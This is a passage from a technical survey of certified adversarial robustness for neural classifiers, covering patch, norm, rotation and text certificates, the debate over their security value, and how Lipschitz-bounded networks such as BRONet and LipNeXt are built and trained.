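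Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a weaker and much cheaper guarantee, which averages over images as well. Their starting point is the cost of smoothing, about 2,000 evaluations of the network per image. They replace most of that work with a proxy that adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Write $\tilde x$ for the attacked version of a clean image $x$. For every attack within radius $r$, the guarantee is

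$$\Pr\big[\text{the prediction at }\tilde x\text{ differs from that at }x,\ \text{and the proxy approves }\tilde x\big]\le\alpha .$$

The probability here is over the clean image, the noise and the images used to set the threshold. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal, as opposed to a pointwise guarantee, which holds for each image.

To set $\lambda$, the operator collects $n$ unlabelled images and runs the expensive certificate on each. Only images that fail it can lead to false approvals. The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which

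$$\frac{1+\text{number of uncertified images that the proxy approves}}{n+1}\ \le\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The right-hand side is stricter than $\alpha$ to allow for the attacker. For $\alpha$ = 5% and $\sigma$ = 0.5, it is 2.7% at an L2 radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. With 500 images, the left-hand side can never drop below 1/501, or 0.2%. No threshold then qualifies at 0.75, and Zargarbashi and colleagues list no result for the basic proxy at that radius. A version with heavier sampling during calibration does reach it.

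On ImageNet at radius 0.14, smoothing certified 70.06% of the predictions. The proxy approved 56.11%, with a measured false-approval rate of 2.29%, and reduced the total number of network evaluations from 2,000 to 51: 50 for the label and one for the proxy's decision. Operators can also run the smoothing certificate only on images that the proxy rejects, which approved 72.35% of the predictions with an average of 829 evaluations.

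The 5% is a share of all images, not of approved ones. If the proxy approves 56% of images, the guarantee still holds when about one approval in eleven is false. The errors can also be concentrated in one class, so a class that makes up 4% of the traffic could receive a false approval every time without breaking the bound. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk can exceed $\alpha$ for rare classes, and they assume that the attacker doesn't control which clean images arrive. They recommend the method for tasks such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the more computationally demanding certificate. The method would be a poor sole safeguard against an attacker who can keep submitting images from the weakest class.

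### Which mistakes count

An ordinary certificate rules out every change of class, including harmless ones. If the operator fears only certain mistakes, a narrower statement is enough. Let $S$ be the set of classes that must never replace the predicted class $c$. The certifier then needs a positive lower bound only on

$$F_c(x+\delta)-\max_{j\in S}F_j(x+\delta)$$

throughout the ball. The prediction may still change, but not to a class in $S$. For example, a stop sign might turn into a yield sign but never into a speed limit.

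A certificate that rules out fewer errors can have a larger radius. In the linear example with three classes, the boundary with the runner-up was 0.3 away and the boundary with the third class was 0.2 away, so the full certificate had radius 0.2. If only confusion with the runner-up is dangerous, a certificate against that error alone has radius 0.3.

Sometimes robustness matters for only one true class. An attacker gains by making a malicious file look harmless, but rarely by doing the reverse, so the useful figure for a malware detector is its certified accuracy on malicious files. Certified accuracy over all classes can hide a failure on one of them. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that a small road-sign network had certificates against stickers for 1.7% of all test images, but for none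 of the 651 speed-limit signs.

### Choosing a norm

On CIFAR-10, the corners of the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 lie at an L2 distance of 1.74, far beyond the L2 radii that researchers usually certify. An L2 radius of 36/255 is a standard choice for Lipschitz-bounded networks. Brightening every value in an image by one level, a change few people would notice, moves the image an L2 distance of 55.4/255, which is already outside that ball.

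Cullen and colleagues give the general conversion. For inputs with $d$ values, a certificate of radius $r$ in the $L_p$ norm covers an $L_q$ ball of radius

$$\min\big(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\big)\,r .$$

In $d$ dimensions, an L2 ball of radius $r$ contains an L-infinity ball of radius $r/\sqrt d$, and $\sqrt d$ is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10. The L2 certificate of 36/255 therefore covers an L-infinity ball of radius only 0.65/255. An L-infinity ball contains the L2 ball of the same radius, so an L-infinity certificate of 8/255 covers an L2 ball of radius 8/255. Neither certificate implies the other. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255, to cover the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255.

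The L-infinity radius guaranteed by a given L2 radius shrinks as images get larger. A 224 × 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so an L2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.09/255. For protection against L-infinity attacks, it is therefore better to use a method that certifies that norm directly.

In practice, researchers often choose the norm that suits their method of proof. An L-infinity ball is a box with a separate interval for each input value, so it suits software that propagates intervals through a network. L2 suits proofs that use Gaussian noise, which is the same in all directions, or orthogonal layers, which preserve L2 length. These are good mathematical reasons to prefer a norm, but they are not evidence that attackers will keep their changes within the corresponding ball.

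### Patches

A sticker changes few pixels but may change them completely. A patch that covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image contains about 1,000 pixels, and repainting them can move the image by an L2 distance of up to 55, nearly 400 times the radius of 36/255. Patch certificates therefore assume that the attacker can paint anything inside one square of known size, placed anywhere in the image, but can't change pixels outside it.

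*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a defence of this kind that works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with square masks, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the patch is. For a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image, Saxena and colleagues use 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, placed five pixels apart.

PatchCleanser first classifies copies of the image, each covered by a different mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it adds a second mask to each copy whose label differs from the majority, trying every mask in turn. If all the new predictions for a copy match that copy's first label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

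A clean test image with true label $y$ is certified if the classifier predicts $y$ under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that takes 666 predictions. To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch, and let $m$ be a mask that hides it. Under $m$, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier predicts $y$ and still does when any second mask is added. A masked copy with a wrong label cannot pass the second test, because adding $m$ hides the patch and changes the prediction to $y$. If the majority label is wrong, the copy under $m$ is in the minority and passes, so PatchCleanser returns $y$. If the majority label is $y$, no dissenting copy passes, so PatchCleanser also returns $y$.

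On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. This result depends on the classifier still recognising an object with two masks over it. It often can't do this with road signs, because a mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. Saxena and colleagues got a certified accuracy of 4.8% from a normally trained ResNet-50 against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. Training the network on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks raised this to 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%. They tested 2,000 images, so sampling error could account for only about three percentage points of the gain in certified accuracy.

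Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report a higher ImageNet figure, 75.5% against a 2% patch, with only one round of masking. Their masks cover every patch position $k$ times. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority. Their theorems concern how many masks this coverage needs, but coverage alone does not make the vote safe. Suppose $k$ is 6 and the six masked copies that hide the patch get the right label. If the patch leaves one other copy correct and turns the rest to a single wrong class, the right label appears seven times instead of six, so the defence returns the majority, which can be the wrong class. The 75.5% therefore needs a further argument before anyone can treat it as a guarantee like PatchCleanser's.

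PatchCleanser's certificates apply to labelled test images, and Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee individual images in deployment. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a guarantee is hard to give. Without a label, the natural rule is to certify an image only if every masked prediction matches the unmasked one. But if a patch has fooled the classifier on a certified image, the mask that hides the patch restores the correct prediction, which differs from the unmasked one. The rule can therefore never certify a successfully attacked copy of the image, even though the defence still recovers the correct label.

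MRCert solves this by checking agreement under up to four masks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel-wide patches. Among the images whose patch fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, certified none. MRCert's certified accuracy on clean images is lower, at 57.8% compared with PatchCURE's 63.5%. For MRCert to guarantee certificates for all patched copies of an image, the image must meet a condition equivalent to resisting two patches, much as a norm-ball certificate for the input as received needs robustness at $2\varepsilon$. For 16-pixel patches, 38.7% of ImageNet images met this condition.

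### Rotations and text edits

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its content unchanged but can alter a large number of pixels near edges, so the rotated image may lie far outside any useful norm ball. The remedy is to bound the angle instead. If $R_\theta x$ is the image $x$ rotated by $\theta$ degrees, a certificate for rotations of up to ten degrees is a proof that

$$\min_{|\theta|\le 10}\Big[F_c(R_\theta x)-\max_{j\ne c}F_j(R_\theta x)\Big]>0 .$$

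To prove that the predicted class stays the same over a range of rotations, the certifier has to bound the classifier's scores over whole intervals of angles. Testing every whole degree is not enough, because the class may change between two tested angles. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers treat other transformations the same way, with a ball around the transformation's parameters. A certificate for rotations covers a rotation combined with pixel noise only if the certifier includes both in the set of perturbations.

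For text, the size of a perturbation is the number of edits it makes. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. With randomized smoothing, its certified accuracy was 84.7% against one inserted token (a word or part of a word), 60.3% against three and 14.5% against five. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate for text that gives a radius in edits from a single evaluation of the network.

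Inserting words into text is an asymmetric perturbation, unlike a change bounded by a norm. If $\tilde x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\tilde x$, so a ball of the same radius works around either a clean image or an attacked one. But if an attacker inserts words, the original is the received text with words deleted. A certifier that examines the received text must therefore cover deletions, even though the attacker only made insertions.

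### Four routes to a certificate

The table compares the main ways of obtaining certificates for norm balls. A forward pass is one ordinary evaluation of the network.

| Route | Guarantee | Usual norm | Cost at training | Cost at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | Deterministic; a radius per input; incomplete | L2 | Special layers or constraints at every training step | One forward pass |
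| Verification of a trained network | Deterministic; a verdict at a fixed radius; complete or incomplete | L-infinity | None beyond ordinary training | From seconds to many minutes per image; may time out |
| Certified training plus verification | Deterministic; a verdict at a fixed radius; complete or incomplete | L-infinity | Bounds through all layers for each batch, with extra time and memory | From one pass of interval bounds to a full verifier run |
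| Randomized smoothing | Probabilistic; a radius per input; incomplete | L2 | Usually training on noisy images | Thousands of forward passes |

The last two columns matter most to an operator who wants to certify each input as it arrives. Mangal and colleagues consider Lipschitz-bounded networks ideal for this because the designer can compute the Lipschitz constant in advance. They regard smoothing and most verification methods as too slow. Cullen and colleagues view smoothing more favourably. Its forward passes are independent, so they can run in parallel, and each processor needs only enough memory to hold the model. Bound propagation may take a single pass, but its memory use limits the size of the network. Smoothing also works with almost any existing classifier, whereas Lipschitz methods restrict the architecture.

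There is little direct evidence on which drawback matters more. Cullen and colleagues point out that papers rarely compare computing time, memory and parallelism across approaches. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, measures verifiers on shared hardware but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks.

### The dispute over security

Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics of certificates but doubt their value for security. They conclude that an operator can rely only on the absence of a certificate, since attacked images can have valid certificates too. Attackers can also leave the norm ball, such as by rotating the image, and current radii are often too small to cover all the changes that people cannot see. Certificates may also help attackers by revealing where adversarial examples cannot be, so Cullen and colleagues want certificates shown only to people with trusted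 access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues' strongest argument is that the word "guarantee" can encourage operators to drop other protections. A certified system without monitoring may be less secure than an uncertified system that is monitored. They grant that partial protection helps, but expect the false confidence to outweigh that benefit.

Mangal and colleagues defend robustness within a norm ball as necessary, though not sufficient, because a classifier that fails when someone shifts each pixel by two grey levels will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. They also argue that no one can write down the set of all images that people would consider equivalent. A designer could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once. A norm ball leaves out many attacks, but it is precise enough to prove that no attack within it can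 succeed, whatever method the attacker uses. The techniques also work for other sets, as the certificates for rotations show.

In studies of vision-based control, classifiers tended to be more accurate on images where they were robust, and more accurate classifiers allowed stronger safety proofs for the complete system. This is a correlation in a few studies, but it suggests a use for certificates that doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is.

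Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example, assuming that the attacker moved the image by no more than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues seem to contradict this when they state that adversarial examples can have certificates, but they do not make that assumption, and they agree that the guarantee holds under it.

The underlying disagreement is about whether operators can justify a bound on the attacker, and what they will do with a certificate if they can't. Neither side has much evidence. Cullen and colleagues cite no deployment in which a certificate led to a breach, and call for studies of how users understand such guarantees. Mangal and colleagues concede that few practitioners have adopted certified defences and that the practical impact remains unclear.

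How useful a certificate is in practice probably depends on the kind of perturbation. An operator can estimate how large a sticker could stay on a road sign before someone removed it, and use that size as the bound for a patch certificate. An attacker who can edit an image file has no comparable reason to keep each pixel change within 8/255. Certified accuracy is still a sound measure of resistance to small changes, but a certificate on an incoming file is weak evidence that the predicted label is safe to act on.

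## Building networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz-bounded network can certify an image in one forward pass because its designer has limited in advance how fast the scores can change with the input. The layers need a Lipschitz bound that is computable and close to the true constant. Training has to produce margins large enough for that bound to give a useful certified radius.

### From a constant to a radius

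Let $L$ be the L2 Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, so that $\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$ for every $x$ and $\delta$. The lead of the predicted class $c$ over a rival $j$ is $F_c-F_j$. This is the dot product of the score list with a vector that has 1 in position $c$, −1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. Class $c$ therefore stays ahead of every rival for all perturbations shorter than

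$$r=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $L=1$ and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. The certificate covers the two smaller radii but not 108/255, which needs a margin of 0.599.

The formula slightly underestimates the distance to the boundary even for a linear classifier. The two-pixel classifier with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 3) has $L=3.62$, so a margin of 1.5 gives a radius of 0.293, while the exact distance is 0.3.

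The margin falls much faster in some networks than in others. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. It was 10.2 at the image and dropped to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network ($L\le1$) had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

### Why layer constants multiply badly

If one layer stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $L_1L_2$. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer $x\mapsto Wx+b$ is the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ lengthens any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. Ten layers of constant 2 give a bound of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.007.

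The true constant may be far smaller. Consider

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has Lipschitz constant 2, but $BA$ leaves every vector unchanged. Ten linear layers that alternate $A$ and $B$ therefore have a true constant of 1, while multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 1,024. Computing the exact constant is not a general solution, because the problem is NP-hard for ordinary networks.

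Spectral normalisation divides each $W$ by its spectral norm, so that the product bound is 1. Software usually estimates the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W$ and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that $W$ stretches most. If the method stops early, the estimate is too small and certificates can be false. The bound is still loose after normalising, though. In the example, normalising halves both matrices, so ten layers now shrink every vector by a factor of 1,024. The margin shrinks by the same factor as the bound, so the certified radius stays the same.

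Orthogonal matrices, with $W^\top W=I$, avoid both problems because they preserve the length of every vector. Products of orthogonal matrices are orthogonal, so ten such layers together have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and don't shrink any vector. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to discard some directions, but a semi-orthogonal matrix, with $WW^\top=I$, still doesn't stretch any vector.

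### Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training

An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, and a Parseval penalty only keeps it approximately orthogonal. Most designs instead train an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and compute $W$ from it with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Training backpropagates through this formula to update $\theta$.

Two popular formulas start from $S=\theta-\theta^\top$, which satisfies $S^\top=-S$. For example,

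$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix exponential $e^S=I+S+\tfrac12S^2+\tfrac16S^3+\cdots$ turns this $S$ into a rotation by one radian:

$$e^{S}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos1&-\sin1\\\sin1&\cos1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.54&-0.84\\0.84&0.54\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Cayley transform $(I-S)(I+S)^{-1}$ turns it into a quarter turn in the other direction.

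Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the matrix exponential but has to truncate its series. In the example, stopping after $\tfrac12S^2$ gives a matrix that lengthens every vector by 12%, and adding two more terms brings the error below 1%. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which truncated SOC layers had constants above 1. The Cayley transform needs no series, but it requires a matrix inverse. Luo and colleagues point out that it also can't produce an orthogonal matrix that reverses any direction.

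Lai and colleagues propose the block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer, which builds $W$ from a tall matrix $V$ with fewer columns than rows:

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

This matrix reverses the directions spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves everything perpendicular to them alone. With a single column $(1,2)$, it is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which sends (3, 4) to (−1.4, −4.8), also of length 5. The formula is exact apart from rounding, and the matrix it inverts is small because $V$ has few columns. Its drawback is that a single BRO layer can only reflect, so it can't produce either of the rotations above. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, however, and in the experiments of Lai and colleagues deep BRO networks were about as accurate as networks built from more flexible orthogonal layers, or slightly better.

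Other designs settle for layers that never stretch but may shrink. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) divides column $i$ of $\theta$ by

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}|}.$$

For $\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the divisors are $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$. The rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of 1, but it shrinks one direction to 41% of its length. If the columns of $\theta$ are already perpendicular and of length 1, the divisors are all 1 and nothing changes. SLL, another design of this type, puts the same kind of rescaling inside a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input:

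$$x\mapsto x-2\theta D^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x+b),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the sums under AOL's square roots. In Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, the related-work discussion notes that AOL and SLL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training even though nothing forces them to.

### Convolutions

Image networks use convolutions, which apply one small kernel of weights at every position. A convolution with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid can be written as a matrix acting on the whole image, with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. This matrix is far too large to orthogonalise directly, and making the kernel orthogonal does not make the large matrix orthogonal.

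The Fourier transform lets the designer orthogonalise a convolution one frequency at a time. It rewrites each channel as a sum of waves. A circular convolution, in which the kernel wraps around the image edges, acts on each frequency separately and multiplies that frequency's channel values by a small complex matrix. The designer applies the Cayley or BRO formula to each of these matrices and transforms back. Since the Fourier transform preserves length up to a fixed factor, the whole convolution is orthogonal. Each layer requires two transforms and arithmetic in complex numbers. The orthogonalised kernel also generally covers the whole image, so the network can't store it as a 3 × 3 kernel. SOC avoids the Fourier transform by applying the exponential series to the convolution itself, but then each layer performs several convolutions, at test time too.

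Hu and colleagues replace convolutions with shifts. They state that a circular convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, in which case it just shifts the image. A length-preserving kernel must have zero overlap with every shifted copy of itself, where overlap means the sum of products of matching entries. If a kernel had two or more nonzero entries, one could shift a copy until only the first and last of them lined up, and the overlap would be their product, which is not zero.

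The argument fails for kernels large enough to wrap around the image and meet themselves. Hu and colleagues state the theorem for kernels of any size, which is too broad, because on a ring of four pixels the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves length. The theorem holds for 3 × 3 kernels on images at least five pixels wide. It doesn't apply to convolutions that mix channels, so BRO convolutions can have many nonzero weights and still preserve length.

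### Nonlinear units and attention

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it discards information, and a 1-Lipschitz network can't compensate by scaling up later. For example, the inputs (3, −4) and (3, −1) are 3 apart, and ReLU maps both to (3, 0). MaxMin, also called MinMax, takes the values in pairs and returns the larger and then the smaller. It leaves these two inputs unchanged, so they stay 3 apart. GroupSort extends this to larger groups by sorting each one. Both only reorder numbers, so they preserve the norm of the activation vector and, during training, of the gradient.

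In a two-class problem, the largest valid radius at $x$ is the distance to the decision boundary, which grows at a rate of exactly 1 as $x$ moves straight away from the boundary. If a 1-Lipschitz score is zero on the boundary and grows more slowly than this distance, it certifies a radius smaller than the true distance.

Standard attention, which transformers use to mix information between positions, has no global Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $s$ and $-s$, with all weights equal to 1. Attention replaces the first token with a weighted average of all three, and the weights depend on the product of the first token with each token. As the first token moves away from 0, the average changes at a rate of $(2s^2+1)/3$, which is 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$.

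Dot-product self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only when its inputs are bounded, and even then the constant can be very large. Researchers have replaced the dot products with squared distances or cosine similarities to get a bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and see these variants as more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

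### Losses that create margins

A correctly classified image counts towards certified accuracy at $\varepsilon$ when its margin exceeds $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, so the training loss has to reward margins of that size. Write $M$ for the score of the true class minus the best other score. The hinge loss charges for any shortfall directly:

$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt2L\varepsilon-M\big).$$

For $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=36/255$, the charge stops once the margin reaches 0.20.

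Offset cross-entropy is a smoother alternative. It subtracts an offset $\xi$, typically $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, from the true class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. The true class must then lead by more than $\xi$ to receive the highest probability. The temperature determines how long training keeps widening an already large margin. With two classes, no offset and $T=1$, a margin of 0.6 gives the true class a probability of only 65%, so the loss remains high. With $T=0.1$, the probability is 99.8%, and widening the margin further barely reduces the loss. Higher temperatures thus raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

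Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classifier. Their GloRo networks have one extra class, written ⊥, which means "not certified at $\varepsilon$". In its tighter form, with a common constant $L$, its score is

$$F_\perp(x)=\max_{j\ne c}F_j(x)+\sqrt2L\varepsilon .$$

If another class scores higher than ⊥, its margin exceeds $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ and the certificate holds. In the example with a margin of 0.5, the score of ⊥ is 0.40 above the runner-up's at 72/255, so the prediction is certified, but at 108/255 it is 0.60 above and ⊥ becomes the top class. Training uses an ordinary classification loss in which ⊥ is never the correct label. GloRo does not need orthogonal layers. It computes $L$ as the product of the layers' spectral norms. A larger $L$ raises the score of ⊥, so the loss also discourages unnecessary steepness.

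A local Lipschitz constant can certify a larger radius than a global one. But Leino and colleagues prove that whenever local constants certify a classifier on a finite set of points, another classifier makes the same predictions on those points and can be certified on all of them using its global constant, though training may not find it. Using the global constant, they reached 63% certified accuracy on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.58, several percentage points above earlier methods.

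*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet, a network built from linear residual blocks, and EMMA (efficient margin maximisation). EMMA raises the scores of the wrong classes before computing cross-entropy, by amounts that depend on the current image. It therefore requires a large margin over the classes that are close, instead of the same margin over every class, which is useful with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

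Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has a limited capacity for margins and should not spend it on images that are already safe. Their logit annealing loss is

$$-T\,(1-p_y)^{\beta}\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class after the offset and temperature. The factor $(1-p_y)^\beta$ fades the loss out as an image becomes safe. With $\beta=2$, it is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 90%.

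Their theoretical case for limited capacity is weak. They show that the margin loss on the training images is at least the error rate minus twice the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the network can fit random labels. A small $L$ limits this complexity, but only to $L$ times the average length of an image, divided by the desired margin. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 27.7, so for $L=1$ and a margin of 1 the limit is about 28. The inequality is informative only for complexities below 0.5.

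The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for large margins, and 0.284 with logit annealing. On ImageNet, logit annealing raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the certified accuracy of BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, by 0.4 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 0.5 points at 108/255.

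### LipNeXt

For years, Lipschitz-bounded networks improved little as they grew. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled to two billion parameters, removes the most time-consuming steps. It uses no convolutions and stores orthogonal matrices directly instead of computing them from unconstrained ones.

The optimiser keeps each matrix $W$ orthogonal by multiplying instead of adding. From the gradient $G$ it keeps only the part that rotates, $S=\tfrac12(W^\top G-G^\top W)$, and then sets

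$$W_{\text{new}}=W\,e^{-\eta S},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. (The actual update also uses running averages of the gradients, as in the common Adam optimiser.) Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too. Since training takes small steps, a few terms of the exponential series are enough. LipNeXt stops after the squared term when the square root of the sum of squared entries in the exponent is below 0.05. In exact arithmetic, such a step lengthens no vector by more than two parts in ten million. These errors add up over thousands of steps, so once per epoch, or pass through the training set, the software replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

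Each block of the network computes

$$\sigma\big(MR^\top\mathcal S(R(x+p))+b\big).$$

Each block adds a learned position signal $p$, mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix $R$, and applies the shift $\mathcal S$, which moves a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of the four directions. It then undoes the mixing and applies a second orthogonal matrix $M$. The nonlinear unit $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and passes the rest unchanged. If it took the absolute value of half the channels instead, it would be equivalent to MaxMin between two rotations. After the last block, the network takes the L2 length of each channel over all positions, which can't increase distances either.

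Removing the shifts reduced certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, because no information moved between positions. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that this loses information about where features were. The choice of nonlinear unit mattered much less, with MaxMin reaching 72.7%.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results without generated training images.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
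|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
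| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than that of a similarly sized BRONet at the smallest radius and 3.4 points higher at the largest. AOL and SLL have higher certified accuracy at 108/255, but their clean accuracy is more than ten points below that of the large LipNeXt. They trade correct predictions on some images for large margins on others. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on CIFAR-10's small training set.

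On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter network had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. A network of the same size, trained separately for radius 1, had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison, LiResNet, had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at radius 1. The improvement at radius 1 is substantial, although clean accuracy was 16 points lower than in the first network. The improvement at 36/255 is small for the size of the network, since BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and two million generated images.

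LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. The one-billion-parameter version took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 for BRONet. Part of the speed comes from 16-bit arithmetic, and a certificate also has to account for the resulting rounding errors.

### More parameters and more images

Hu and colleagues measured how network size affects accuracy on 400 of ImageNet's classes. Each result gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at radius 1. Width is the number of channels, and depth is the number of blocks.

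| Width, at depth 32 | Result | Depth, at width 2,048 | Result | Depth × width, at one billion parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% / 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% / 22.4% | 8 × 8,192 | 49.5% / 28.6% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% / 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% / 24.7% | 16 × 5,792 | 50.4% / 29.2% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% / 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% / 26.2% | 32 × 4,096 | 51.7% / 30.0% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% / 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% / 26.9% | 64 × 2,896 | 51.2% / 29.6% |
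| 4,096 | 51.7% / 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% / 26.8% | 128 × 2,048 | 50.1% / 28.9% |

Each step down the width column doubles the parameters and adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stops helping after 64 blocks. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 36/255, so certified accuracy improves steadily but slowly as models grow.

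On CIFAR-10, more training images help much more. Researchers generate them with diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic pictures. Adding four million generated images to the 50,000 real ones raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3% at 36/255 and from 42.5% to 54.5% at 108/255. With the same approach, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 79.2% and 54.9% at those radii. A 512-million-parameter version reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. With generated images, these networks exceed AOL's 49.0% at the largest radius without its low clean accuracy.

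The choice of layer matters less than the data. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in one architecture and trained every network with logit annealing and generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and BRO scored highest. The comparison was not fully controlled, because some of the Fourier-based layers used so much memory that their networks had to be shallower.

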